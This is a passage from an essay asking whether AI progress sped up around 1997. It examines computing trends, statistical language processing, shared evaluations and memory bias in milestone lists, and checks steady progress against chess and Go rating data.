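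Włodzisław Duch, a Polish specialist in computational intelligence, objected that AI needed the right structure as well as speed. Japan's large AI project of the 1980s had also advertised the speed of its machines, measured in logical inferences per second, and little had come of it. Moravec replied that the robots around him could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s but now drove across the country. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of faster computers from that of better programs written over the same years.

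Another commentator, Anders Sandberg, doubted that MIPS was a good unit, because the same computer can score very differently on different test programs and an instruction may do more work on one design than on another. He thought MIPS was acceptable for similar programs on similar machines, but otherwise accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Moravec replied that he had used several standard test suites, which usually agreed to within a factor of two. An error of that size could explain the mismatch between 256 and 500 MIPS, but not a rise of several hundredfold. Sandberg also asked, "How much do algorithms matter?", which Moravec did not settle in his reply.

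### From rules to statistics

Algorithms did change, and the change is easiest to date in language processing. A program with hand-written rules improves when a specialist adds knowledge to it. In his history of the field's quiet years in Communications of the ACM, Haigh remembers teachers showing how hard this is with the sentences "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". For a rule-based program to parse both correctly, someone must encode the fact that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. A statistical program needs only enough text to learn which words tend to occur together.

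Church (2007), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, gives the formula for a typical task, deciding whether "bank" in a sentence means a river bank or a financial one. The program multiplies together, for every nearby word, the ratio

P(word | river bank) / P(word | financial bank)

The program estimates these probabilities by counting words in examples that people have labelled. Suppose "fishing" is twenty times as common near "bank" when it means a river bank, and "account" is five times as common when it means a financial one. A sentence with both words scores 20 × 1/5 = 4, which is more than 1, so the program chooses the river. Nobody has to write a rule about fishing, and researchers can improve the program by giving it more text. Text and computing were both getting cheaper.

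This is a plausible reason for a lasting change of pace, because the program's quality then depends on things that grow exponentially instead of on the labour of specialists. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM had already been applying the idea to speech since the 1970s, training its system on 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust suits. Church calls the 1990s a revival of methods popular in the 1950s.

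Hall, Jurafsky and Manning, in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, used a program to sort about 12,500 computational linguistics papers into topics by the words they used. Papers on probabilistic models began to increase around 1988. Of the ten papers from that year that best fitted the new topics, six were about speech or came from researchers who had worked on it, so the methods probably came into language processing from speech recognition. Statistical methods then spread quickly. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, recall that very few papers at the field's main conferences were statistical in 1990, and that almost all were a decade later.

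Other parts of AI moved toward probabilistic methods at about the same time. In 1988 Judea Pearl published a book on Bayesian networks, which connect beliefs to observations and revise the probability of each belief as evidence arrives. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig emphasized such methods in a 1995 textbook that soon became standard.

Published papers show what researchers were working on, not how well their systems performed. In explaining the revival, Church writes that the field had been "banging its head" on very hard problems, and that he and his colleagues proposed to pick "low hanging fruit" instead, such as labelling each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. Researchers who move from hard problems to easy ones will report more successes even if their methods are no better. Hall and colleagues found a matching shift, with papers on meaning and understanding declining sharply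 between 1978 and 2001. Some of the apparent speed-up in language processing may therefore have come from a better choice of problems.

### Tests that everyone had to take

In the same years, researchers changed how they judged each other's work. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) describes how funding worked during the AI boom, when Church was a graduate student. At the end of each grant, researchers declared its problems solved and proposed something more ambitious. When Church was preparing a paper on labelling parts of speech in 1988, people told him that the problem was already solved, along with the rest of syntax. It was not, and the audience was pleased to see a program that worked.

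Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, revived funding for speech and language research in the mid-1980s by insisting on measurement. Church and Hestness think no other kind of programme could have got money in America at the time. According to the abstract of a 2011 AAAS conference talk, DARPA had organised most of this research around shared tests since 1987, at first to protect itself against fraud. Wayne wrote in a 1991 summary, *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, that the work would "emphasize objective performance evaluation".

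In these evaluations, every team received the same task and training data, ran its system on test material it had not seen, and was scored in the same way. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that did not enter a system itself, ran many of the tests for DARPA. In the Message Understanding Conferences, which only researchers who entered a system could attend, programs read reports of events and filled in forms with details such as the type, target and perpetrator of a terrorist attack. In another series, from 1990 to 1994, people asked computers spoken questions about flights and fares.

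Shared tests could speed up progress by letting a team prove that its method was better, so that rivals could adopt it instead of arguing. Newcomers also needed less equipment and fewer connections, because the data came with the task. But most laboratories could not collect enough data themselves. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the shortage of data was holding back research, and that the Linguistic Data Consortium began work in 1992 to relieve it.

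Some evidence suggests that the government evaluations changed the field. *Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky, 2012) traced about 11,000 authors through the topics on which they published. It compared years by which pairs of topics had authors in common, and a program grouped similar years into four periods, 1980–1988, 1989–1994, 1995–2001 and 2002–2008. The second period coincides with the evaluations, which drew in speech researchers and led many authors towards probabilistic methods. Of the fifty most prolific authors who first appeared in 1989, twenty-five worked on speech. Sixteen of them stopped publishing in the field's conferences once the evaluations ended, but nine stayed, mostly by switching to work on language.

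By contrast, none of the years from 1995 to 2001 closely resembled any other, and Anderson and colleagues call the period transitory. Authors were moving between topics while the field settled on what to do next. Progress could still have been faster, since people may change topics because they have found something better, but this gives little reason to think that a new way of working took hold in the late 1990s.

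Shared tests may have sped up progress, but this is hard to check because they are also the main source of measurements. Where reliable scores begin only when the tests begin, nobody can compare the pace before and after. Test scores can also improve faster than the abilities people want. Church and Hestness describe a large gap, which they name after the speech researcher Jack Godfrey, between systems' performance in academic contests and on the sponsors' real tasks.

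### The web and paying customers

Text became abundant over the same decade. In the 1980s researchers had considered the one-million-word Brown Corpus large. By 1993 many laboratories had hundreds of millions of words. At the end of the decade, Church reported in *What's Happened Since the First SIGDAT Meeting?* that experiments on many gigabytes were routine and that everyone had access to the web. A gigabyte holds very roughly 170 million English words, so the text used in an ordinary experiment had grown more than a hundredfold in about ten years.

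Much of this growth came before the web was large. The web did make text available to almost anyone, and it is one of the few candidate causes specific to the second half of the 1990s. But it could help only programs that learned from text, so it did nothing for Deep Blue and little for road-following robots.

Commercial demand also came late. Bell Labs had worked since the mid-1980s on neural networks that read handwritten digits, using data from the US Postal Service, and in 1996 NCR built the technology into its cheque-reading machines. Church wrote in 1999 that any software store had "a shelf full" of speech recognition and translation products. He thought the big difference since 1993 was that large collections of text were now affecting ordinary users.

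Growth in the practical use of AI probably followed from better abilities more than it caused them. Sales can pay for further research, but only once there is a product to sell, so if demand sped up progress, the effect should appear mostly after 2000. Anderson and colleagues suggest something similar for language processing, where researchers became increasingly likely to stay in the field from 2002 to 2008. They think industry and government money may be the reason, though they did not test this.

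### A smaller field, or a scattered one

Luke Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick have argued that forecasters should measure the effort behind AI progress in funding, quality-adjusted researcher-years and computing power instead of calendar years. Growth in the first two seems unlikely to have made progress faster in the 1990s. Attendance at AI conferences fell for most of the decade and, by Haigh's account, did not fully recover until the early 2010s. A shortage of grants left fewer places for graduate students and young researchers. Church puts the worst of the funding slump at 1987 to 1993.

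American AI research also depended heavily on one funder. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) lists health, science and space agencies among the funders of AI but describes DARPA's role as pivotal. A change in DARPA's priorities could therefore affect much of the field, as Wayne's evaluations did in speech and language.

Attendance at AI conferences probably exaggerates the decline in AI research, because people who did it increasingly called it something else. By the 1990s, many companies described their rule-based programs as "business logic". Specialists in neural networks had held their own conference since 1987 and often preferred the label "machine learning". When attendance recovered, it was spread over about a dozen specialised conferences instead of two general ones. After the government evaluations ended, authors in computational linguistics became less likely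 to stay in the field, but they were still more likely to stay than before 1989.

The number of people working on what would now count as AI may have held steady or even grown. But a large increase in effort seems unlikely, so any speed-up would have had to come from better tools and methods. The slump may even have helped improve the methods. Church thinks researchers accepted statistics partly because they were short of money and wanted results they could rely on.

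### When should progress have sped up?

Most of these causes began too early for a turning point in 1997:

| Possible cause | When it changed | When abilities should have begun to improve faster |
|---|---|---|
| Faster computers for typical researchers | About 1990 | Early 1990s, mainly in real-time tasks |
| Statistical methods | 1988 to about 1992 in language, earlier in speech | Early 1990s |
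| Shared tests | 1987 to 1989 | About 1990, in the fields tested |
| Abundant text | Early 1990s, then the web | Mid to late 1990s, in language |
| Commercial demand | 1996 to 1999 | After 2000 |

One reasonable argument for the later date is that results take time to appear. By Moravec's figures, researchers' computers passed 30 MIPS in 1994 and would have reached the 100 MIPS needed for following roads in late 1995 or early 1996. Navlab crossed the United States in 1995, which roughly fits. A change of pace in 1990 could therefore produce its first famous successes five or six years later. But the change would still date from 1990, and a forecaster who started measuring in 1997 would miss its first seven years.

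Moravec also thought that the computing power of machines in general had gone from doubling every 18 months in the 1980s to doubling every 12 months in the late 1990s. That would be a substantial rise in yearly growth, from about 59% to 100%, but he had only a few years of data on the newest trend. It is also a much smaller change than the one he described for AI researchers in 1990, when the computing power available to them went from no growth to doubling every year.

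The other reply is that the causes depended on each other. IBM's speech group had the statistical method and the text by 1984, but it needed a mainframe and a night of computing for each sentence. A laboratory with a fast workstation but no text would also have been stuck. When a task needs a method, data and computing power, progress speeds up only once all three are available, which for some tasks may well have been in the late 1990s. On this view, though, progress should have sped up earlier in road following, which needed no large collection of text, and later in software that learned from the web.

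## How can a list of milestones show a speed-up that never happened?

Faster computers, statistical methods and shared tests could have sped up AI in the 1990s. But milestones on a list can cluster near the present even without a speed-up, simply because people remember recent events better than old ones. The clearest account of this selection effect comes from a paper about history in general, whose author had found such clustering himself and was not sure it was real.

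### A historian in 1525

*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (Schmidhuber, 2006) lists the great breakthroughs of computing: Wilhelm Schickard's mechanical calculator (1623), Charles Babbage's idea of a program-controlled computer (1830s), the basic theory and first working machines (1931 to 1941), and the World Wide Web (1990). The intervals between them are roughly 200, 100 and 50 years. If the intervals keep halving, the next breakthrough would come in 2015, 25 years after the web, and the one after that 12½ years later. The sum 25 + 12½ + 6¼ + … never exceeds 50, so all remaining breakthroughs would arrive by 2040.

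Schmidhuber then found the same pattern in all of human history. He counted back from 2040 in 80-year lifetimes and put the spread of modern humans from Africa at 512 lifetimes, agriculture at 128, writing at 64, the first steam engines at 4 and the first commercial computers at 1. The fit is looser than it appears, because his entry for 8 lifetimes covers about three centuries, beginning with an empire that stretched from Korea to Germany and ending with the Reformation.

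He told his readers to treat the list with caution. He would turn 77 in 2040 and admitted that he very much wanted to see history converge, so he might notice the events that fitted and ignore the others. He also imagined a historian in 1525 doing the same thing. Printing had reached Europe around 1444, Columbus had crossed the Atlantic 48 years later, and the Reformation had begun 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, the next great event would come in 1528 and history would converge in 1540.

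Schmidhuber suggested that people's memories and history books may give equal space to intervals that double in length going back in time. For example, events from two to four lifetimes ago would get as much space as events from four to eight lifetimes ago, an interval twice as long. Important events would then always seem to accelerate towards the time of writing, which might explain why there has "never been a shortage of prophets" who think that the end is near. He also mentioned a steeper rule, in which the memory left for everything older than n years is proportional to 1/n, so each interval gets half as much space as the next more recent one. Both rules are guesses that Schmidhuber did not test.

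### One event at each doubling

To apply the equal-memory rule to AI, suppose that notable results have arrived at a constant rate since 1950, and that a writer remembers one result at each doubling of distance. One writer makes a list in 2014 and another in 2026:

| Years before writing | List from 2014 | List from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1950 | 1962 |
| 32 | 1982 | 1994 |
| 16 | 1998 | 2010 |
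| 8 | 2006 | 2018 |
| 4 | 2010 | 2022 |
| 2 | 2012 | 2024 |

The first writer lists two events from the 48 years before 1998 and four from the next 16 years, and will probably conclude that AI took off in the late 1990s. The second writer lists no events from the late 1990s and will date the take-off to about 2010. Both are right about each event they list, but they have forgotten more of the older events than the recent ones.

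Such a list looks very convincing on a chart with logarithmic scales, on which each step along an axis multiplies the value instead of adding to it. Plot each event's distance from the present on one axis and the gap until the next event on the other. An event 32 years back is followed by one 16 years back, so the gap is 16 years, and in general

gap = distance / 2, so log(gap) = log(distance) − log(2)

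This is the equation of a straight line. The date of writing does not appear in it, so both writers get the same line, as would someone writing in 1990 or 2100. If a writer remembered one event each time the distance tripled, the gaps would be two-thirds of the distance, and the line would be parallel but slightly higher.

A real exponential speed-up would give a steep curve on the same chart, not a straight line. If the gaps between events halve every ten years, for example, then the gaps 10, 20, 40 and 80 years ago were 2, 4, 16 and 256 times as long as today's. For a real process to produce the straight line, its pace must be heading for infinity just as somebody draws the chart. That would be a remarkable coincidence, and forgetting explains the line much more easily.

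### The moving-start test

If a speed-up comes only from memory, it should start later in later lists. In the example above, it always starts 16 years before the time of writing. A real speed-up in 1997 should appear at 1997 in every list.

Longer lists allow a finer comparison. Suppose again that the pace never changed, and that a compiler remembers ten events for each doubling of distance, beginning one year before the time of writing. The rule then gives these counts by decade:

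| Decade | List from 2000 | List from 2010 | List from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1960s | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1970s | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 1980s | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 1990s | 33 | 10 | 6 |
| 2000s | – | 33 | 10 |
| 2010s | – | – | 33 |

The list from 2000 has more than three times as many events in the 1990s as in the 1980s, which looks like a sharp speed-up. In the 2020 list the ratio is only one and a half, and it keeps falling towards 1 in later lists. If more really did happen in the 1990s, the ratio should also fall at first, but then settle well above 1. The most informative comparison is therefore between two old decades in a recent list, because the most recent decade always looks crowded.

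Published claims about the speed-up allow a rough version of the test, and the result is mixed. Moravec and the World Economic Forum each placed its start within the seven years before they wrote, but two texts from the 2020s placed it in the late 1980s or the 1990s. If the dates depended only on memory, the speed-up should fall about the same number of years before each claim was written, but the gaps range from four years to about thirty.

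Some lists do not follow the memory rule. A history slide from a 2006 course at the National University of Singapore has twelve entries up to 1995. Eight begin before 1970, including the Dartmouth workshop and Samuel's checkers program, and only four begin between 1970 and 1995. The equal-memory rule predicts about twice as many in the later period as in the earlier one. Teachers apparently remember a field's founding better than the decades that followed, so a course history can make progress seem to slow down. But twelve entries is a very small sample, and several cover more than a decade each.

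Counts also vary because compilers disagree about what belongs on a list. Trinity College's *Artificial Intelligence Time Line*, which takes its entries from Kurzweil's 1999 book, includes the transistor and the early computer ENIAC, neither of which is on the Singapore slide. Compilers also copy from each other. Once Deep Blue has become the standard example, later authors will repeat it, and the speed-up will still appear to start in 1997 whether or not anything changed then.

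People may also recognize a milestone late, which has the opposite effect of forgetting one. In 1997 Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter published long short-term memory, a kind of neural network that can use information from much earlier in a sequence. Few people making a list in 1998 would have thought of it. In 2006 Schmidhuber still described networks of this general type as getting a second wave of attention after early disappointments. A later list that includes long short-term memory adds an event to the late 1990s that earlier lists lacked.

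### Kurzweil's charts

The best-known charts of this kind are in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), a book about a predicted period in which people merge with machines far more intelligent than themselves. Kurzweil plotted the great events of evolution and technology on two logarithmic scales and got a nearly straight line. It ran from the origin of life, two billion years before the next event, to the personal computer, fourteen years before the World Wide Web. He anticipated the objection that he had picked events to fit. He wrote that the line did "not depend on my particular selection of events", and supported this with a second chart that combined fifteen lists by different authors.

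The physicist Theodore Modis had collected the lists that Kurzweil used. According to *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006), all the data came from two of Modis's own articles, where he had warned that some of the lists were not independent. He had received one list without dates and added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and the other lists had heavily influenced both. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted on the internet. Kurzweil reached a total of fifteen by counting Modis's average of thirteen of the lists as another list.

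Schmidhuber pointed out that all fifteen of Kurzweil's historians were contemporaries and presumably shared the same bias. Their agreement makes it less likely that the line comes from one person's taste, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the date of writing. To do that, Kurzweil would have needed lists from different centuries.

In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum complained that the chart seemed to show the singularity as imminent instead of forty years away. The dates support him. If the personal computer dates from 1976 and the web from 1990, the personal computer was about 29 years old when the book appeared in 2005. The 14-year gap between the two was about half the personal computer's distance from the present, just as in the doubling list. If the intervals had been halving towards 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, the gap would have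 been about 35 years.

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, generalised the point in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium. He argued that someone who drew the same chart in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was happening then, and so would someone who drew it when cities appeared or when radio was invented. Kelly disputed the idea of a unique moment, but he accepted that technology was accelerating and thought it always had been.

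Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that one should not extend a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis. He took his forecasts from other charts, with an ordinary time axis, and said that the disputed charts were meant only to show that there had been acceleration. This answers Drum well but Schmidhuber poorly, because the memory argument casts doubt on whether the acceleration happened.

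Modis himself came close to accepting that argument. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he reduced his lists to 28 combined milestones, spanning fifteen billion years from the Big Bang to the internet. On average, each is about 2.2 times as far back as the next, which is close to the doubling rule. In an afterthought, he played devil's advocate and asked whether there might be no acceleration at all. He wrote that important events become scarcer in collective memory the further back one looks, and that this alone "would suffice to explain" the pattern. He mentioned a woman who had told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, and wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what either was.

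He also calculated that, if the exponential pattern continued, the next milestones would come in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. New milestones would arrive every six days by 2022, and change would become infinite less than a year later. An S-shaped curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off, fitted his data about equally well and put the next milestone in 2033. The exponential forecast has failed, but someone compiling a list in 2026 could easily fill the years since 2009 with important events and draw a new straight line that points to 2026.

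In a reply printed with Modis's 2012 chapter, Kurzweil wrote that his thesis concerned the price-performance of information technology, such as the number of calculations per second that a constant dollar buys. He said this had grown exponentially for more than a century and was not slowing down, because whenever one technology reached its limits, a new one had taken over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. This evidence is much stronger than the milestone charts, because anyone can measure the speed and price of an old computer without deciding whether it was historic. But it shows growth in a resource that AI uses, which doesn't establish how quickly AI's abilities improved.

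Charts of a measured series can still mislead. In the 2006 review, Modis drew one exponential curve at four vertical scales. The curve seemed to take off at time 70 on one scale and at time 7 on another, although an exponential has no turning point.

### A count that showed decline

The physicist Jonathan Huebner also counted historic events, and concluded that innovation had been slowing since the nineteenth century. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a reference book on the history of science and technology, and divided the number of events per year by the world's population. A smooth curve through the results peaks in 1873 and then falls. Huebner estimated that technology had already reached 85% of its economic limit.

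Most of the decline in Huebner's rate comes from dividing innovations by population. By his own account there were more innovations in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, but population grew even faster, by a factor of 3.77 between 1900 and 2000. If innovations per year had tripled over the same period, his rate would still have fallen by a fifth. He noted that dividing by world income per head instead would make the decline 2.55 times as steep. Innovations per person may be the right measure for asking whether inventing has become harder, but the pace of progress depends on the total, which still rises when twice as many people each achieve slightly less.

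The equal-memory rule predicts that a book from 2004 should list nearly five times as many events for the twentieth century as for the nineteenth. In his data, the increase was less than fourfold, since it was smaller than the growth in population, which did not quite quadruple even from 1900 to 2000. Editors who search each period systematically can apparently reduce the bias toward recent events, but not eliminate it. The book has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, and a historian in 2100 would be unlikely to keep them all.

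Huebner also used patent counts, which do not depend on anyone's memory. The number of patents that the US Patent Office granted to American residents, per head of population, peaked in 1916. According to Reason's *Creative Accounting*, the rate had halved by 1985 but was back to 75% of its peak by 1999. That 50% rise in fourteen years roughly coincides with the speed-up that AI histories describe. However, the rate covers every kind of technology, and it can rise because patent rules or companies' patenting habits change.

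### The AI effect and publicity

Two other filters are more specific to AI. The first is the AI effect, the habit of no longer calling something AI once machines do it routinely. For example, people relabelled rule-based programs as "business logic". Marvin Minsky thought of intelligence as a moving horizon of unsolved problems, and on that view any solved problem soon drops out of the subject.

The effect removes a larger share of old achievements than of new ones, because old ones have had longer to become routine. Suppose that AI produces one notable achievement a year, and that each has a 5% chance every year of ceasing to count as AI. About 60% of achievements still count after ten years, 36% after twenty and 13% after forty. A list of those that still count will contain, on average, about 8 from the latest decade, 5 from the one before, then 3, 2 and 1. Each decade has about two-thirds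 more entries than the one before, although the real pace never changed.

This steady loss is more misleading than the doubling rule in one respect. It produces ordinary exponential growth, so the counts make a straight line on a chart with an ordinary time axis, the kind that Kurzweil considered valid to extend. Changing the axis therefore does not remove the selection effect. The 5% is only an illustration, and the true rate must vary a good deal, since chess programs still appear on every list after decades of beating people, while hardly anyone lists mail sorting.

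Publicity makes some achievements more likely to enter the record. Deep Blue and Watson played famous champions in public, while EQP produced its proof without an opponent or an audience. A company that funds research has a reason to choose a contest the public will understand, and this practice may have become more common as AI companies grew. The web also made reports of recent events much easier to find than reports from the 1970s.

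The moving-start test cannot distinguish real progress from changes in how events were publicized or preserved. Ordinary forgetting depends on the distance from the present, so the apparent speed-up it creates starts later in later lists. But if companies began to stage more public contests in the late 1990s, or if the web began to preserve more news, the apparent speed-up would start in the late 1990s in every later list. A start that stays in place would therefore rule out forgetting as the whole explanation, but not these other changes.

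### What a biased list leaves open

None of this shows that the pace was constant. If the memory rule produces the same six dates for a field that is speeding up and for one that is standing still, the list is not evidence for either. Someone who thought a speed-up was 60% likely before reading the list should still think so afterwards. A sceptic who concludes from the bias that nothing changed is repeating the enthusiast's mistake of inferring the pace from the list. Schmidhuber was careful not to do this, and ended with a question about memory without withdrawing his claim that methods were improving quickly.

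A biased list can also show a real change if the change is large enough. Globaïa's *Artificial Intelligence Timeline*, in a version from April 2026, has 529 entries, beginning with the game of tic-tac-toe around 1300 BC. Only 25 of them date from 1854 or earlier, including the legend of the Golem and the novel *Frankenstein*. Going back from 1854 to 1300 BC doubles the distance from 2026 a little more than four times, so that period has about six entries per doubling. The remaining entries, some of which are projections of the future, average nearly 70 per doubling. The equal-memory rule cannot explain a tenfold difference, but the invention of electronic computers after 1854 can.

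The supposed change in the late 1990s is much smaller than that, and detecting it would take a better list. A historian could make one by always waiting ten years before judging a result, collecting the results of 1985 that specialists considered important in 1995, the results of 1995 that they considered important in 2005, and so on. Every result would then have had the same ten years to be forgotten or to stop counting as AI, so forgetting alone could not create a trend. Changes in publicity and in the number of specialists would still distort the counts, and the counts would be evidence only about the weak claim, that successes became more frequent.

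## Could steady progress produce a burst of milestones?

Steady progress could produce a burst of milestones in the late 1990s, even on a fairly compiled list, because the number of milestones depends on how hard the tasks are as well as on how fast abilities improve.

### The flood

Moravec pictured this as a "landscape of human competence" that advancing computers slowly flood. Arithmetic and rote memorisation lie in the lowlands, and theorem proving and chess in the foothills. Movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, the skills that mattered longest for human survival, are on the peaks. The water began to cover the lowlands around 1950 and had reached the foothills when Moravec wrote in 1997. He expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

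Moravec used the flood to explain which skills machines would match next, but it also shows how steady progress could produce a burst. Water that rises one metre a year covers much more new ground on a plain than on a steep slope. Someone who measured only the flooded area would see it grow suddenly when the water reached a plain, even though the water never rose any faster.

To make this exact, let ability rise by r points a year, and let f be the number of tasks per point of difficulty. In one year the level rises r points and passes about r × f tasks, so

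milestones per year = r × f(current ability)

Now take 100 tasks whose difficulties follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Ability starts at zero in 1956 and rises one point a year. The table shows how many tasks fall to machines in each decade, and what would happen if the yearly gain doubled to two points in 1996:

| Period | Tasks passed at a steady pace | Tasks passed if the pace doubles in 1996 |
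|---|---|---|
| 1976–86 | 2 | 2 |
| 1986–96 | 14 | 14 |
| 1996–2006 | 34 | 68 |
| 2006–16 | 34 | 16 |
| 2016–26 | 14 | 0 |

If progress is steady, almost no milestones occur in the first twenty years. The rate then rises from about one every two years in 1986 to four a year in 2006. Forgetting does not contribute to this burst, so the burst would pass the moving-start test.

A real doubling of the rate of progress makes the burst higher and shorter, but the counts alone can't show that it happened. Suppose ability keeps rising one point a year, but the tasks above difficulty 40 lie twice as close together, so that a task at 60 moves down to 50. The counts are then exactly those in the last column. A list of milestones gives only the product of r and f, so finding r requires a separate measure of how difficult the tasks are. Yearly scores on a fixed test would show whether r had doubled.

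The example assumes that the tasks' difficulties follow a bell curve, but they need not. If the difficulties were evenly spaced, steady progress would produce milestones at a steady rate, with no burst. The example also assumes that people work on all 100 tasks from the start and never add harder ones, which is why the burst ends in a slump.

The most doubtful assumption is that ability is a single number that rises for all tasks together. Researchers sometimes summarise AI systems this way, but Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest score on Epoch's general index in September 2026, led on mathematics tests and not on software engineering. If ability rose separately for each task, a burst could still occur, as long as several abilities happened to reach human level at about the same time.

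### Forty years of chess

Chess offers a test of this idea because ratings for chess programs go back to the 1950s. On Moravec's chart, the best machines climb steadily from about 800 points in 1956, a beginner's level, to over 2700 in 1997, an average of roughly 46 points a year. The machine that beat Kasparov is the last point in this steady climb. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) notes that Moravec doesn't appear to have given sources for his ratings.

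Other records show a similar trend. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gathered results for programs from 1957 to 2019 and found an average gain of 37.6 points a year. Prost (2012), in *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society*, called the slope from the mid-1960s to 2011 "strikingly linear". These records are not fully independent, though. Prost relied on a compilation by Muehlhauser, who took many of the older ratings from a book by Moravec.

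A straight line also has a good explanation. In the 1970s Ken Thompson made versions of his chess computer Belle play each other at different search depths, and found that looking one half-move further ahead was worth about 200 points. According to an estimate in Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), each extra half-move requires a machine about six times as fast. The computing power that chess programs used grew by about 38% a year in the data of Thompson and colleagues, so a sixfold increase took about five and a half years. Gaining 200 points in that time works out to 36 points a year, almost exactly the rate they observed.

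The match is a little too close, because it leaves no gains for better programs to explain. Ken Thompson also found that searching deeper brought smaller rating gains above 2,000 points, a level the best programs reached around 1980. Better software probably made up for those shrinking gains. Even so, exponential growth in computing power can produce steady growth in ratings.

### Looking for jumps

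AI Impacts did the most systematic check, using the top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The association played programs against one another on standard hardware, over thousands of games at tournament speed.

AI Impacts was looking for what it calls discontinuities, which it measures in years of progress:

discontinuity = (gain since the last data point ÷ usual gain per year) − years since the last data point

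AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years of progress it represents at the previous rate, minus the years that actually passed. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts counts a discontinuity of ten years as substantial and one of a hundred years as large. The researchers also judge whether each jump clearly breaks an established trend, because an odd result means little in a series that was already erratic.

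AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in chess. It treats 1997 as the year chess programs became superhuman, but the ratings for that year are unremarkable. The best program on the rating list gained 81 points, compared with an average of 59 a year until then, which put it less than five months ahead of the earlier trend. The list omits Deep Blue because it did not run on standard hardware.

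The largest jump came in 2008, when the best rating rose by 303 points. The average gain until then had been 57 a year, so the best rating made a little over five years' progress in one year, which put it about four years ahead of the trend. It jumped partly because the association moved to computers with processors twice as fast and four times as many cores, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points, and partly because a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* separates these effects using two other rating lists, which also jumped that year without any change of hardware.

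The best rating then hardly moved for five years, and by 2013 it was slightly below the old trend. So the 2008 jump was a one-off that brought a few years' gains forward without increasing the pace of progress.

The method would have found much larger jumps if there had been any. AI Impacts (2015) applied it to 38 measures of technology, from the speed of transatlantic messages to the power of explosives, and found a discontinuity of at least ten years in 20 of them. It had picked technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so this is not the usual rate, but the result suggests that chess progress doesn't look smooth merely because the test is bad at detecting jumps.

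However, looking for jumps is a poor way to find a change of pace. A program that had gained 50 points a year and began to gain 80 would show a discontinuity of only 0.6 years at first. The size of this "jump" would then shrink as the faster years entered the average. To find a change of pace it is better to compare the slopes before and after 1997:

| Period | Best rating on the Swedish list | Average gain per year |
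|---|---|---|
| 1984–1997 | 1631 to 2418 | 61 |
| 1997–2007 | 2418 to 2935 | 52 |
| 2007–2020 | 2935 to 3573 | 49 |

If anything, progress slowed down. The early figure may be high because the list began with small home chess computers, which had a lot of catching up to do. The association also sometimes lowered all its ratings to keep them in line with human ones, by about 70 points in 1989 and 100 in 2000, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Adding back the 100 points would raise the gain for 1997–2007 to 62 a year, the same as in the earlier period, and adding back the 70 as well would put the earlier period ahead again, so neither correction produces a speed-up.

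Chess is consistent with steady progress. The best machines improved at much the same pace for decades, and 1997 is famous because one of them beat the world champion that year. It is uncertain when machines overtook the best human player, because one match win does not prove a higher rating. No program on the Swedish list passed the best human rating until 2006, when Rybka reached 2902, above Kasparov's record of 2851. By that measure, AI Impacts calculates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman.

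### Go

Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones, is much harder for computers than chess. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go, and an unfinished Go position is difficult to score. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. The leading program that year, Handtalk, won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it an eleven-stone head start.

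The early record is poor because Go programs rarely entered human tournaments. The best evidence from the 1990s is a series of prize matches against strong young players, who gave the programs fewer and fewer extra stones. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* puts progress in these matches at slightly under one stone a year, but it was uneven. The handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and over another three years it did not change.

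In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search. A program using it evaluates a position by playing thousands of partly random games from there to the end and counting the wins. It tries the moves that have done best so far most often, and it doesn't need a formula to score unfinished positions. Go programs soon reached the level of an advanced amateur on a small board. On the full board, good programs improved by about one rank a year on a popular Go server over the following years.

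A rank is worth roughly one stone, so this pace is only slightly faster than in the 1990s. The new method was clearly a large advance, but the data are too rough to show whether it sped up progress or kept it going after the older methods stopped producing gains. Thompson and colleagues found an average gain of 84 points a year since the 1970s. Differences in computing power explained 49% of the variation in strength among Go programs, compared with 88% in chess, so new ideas could have mattered more in Go.

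### Was AlphaGo above trend?

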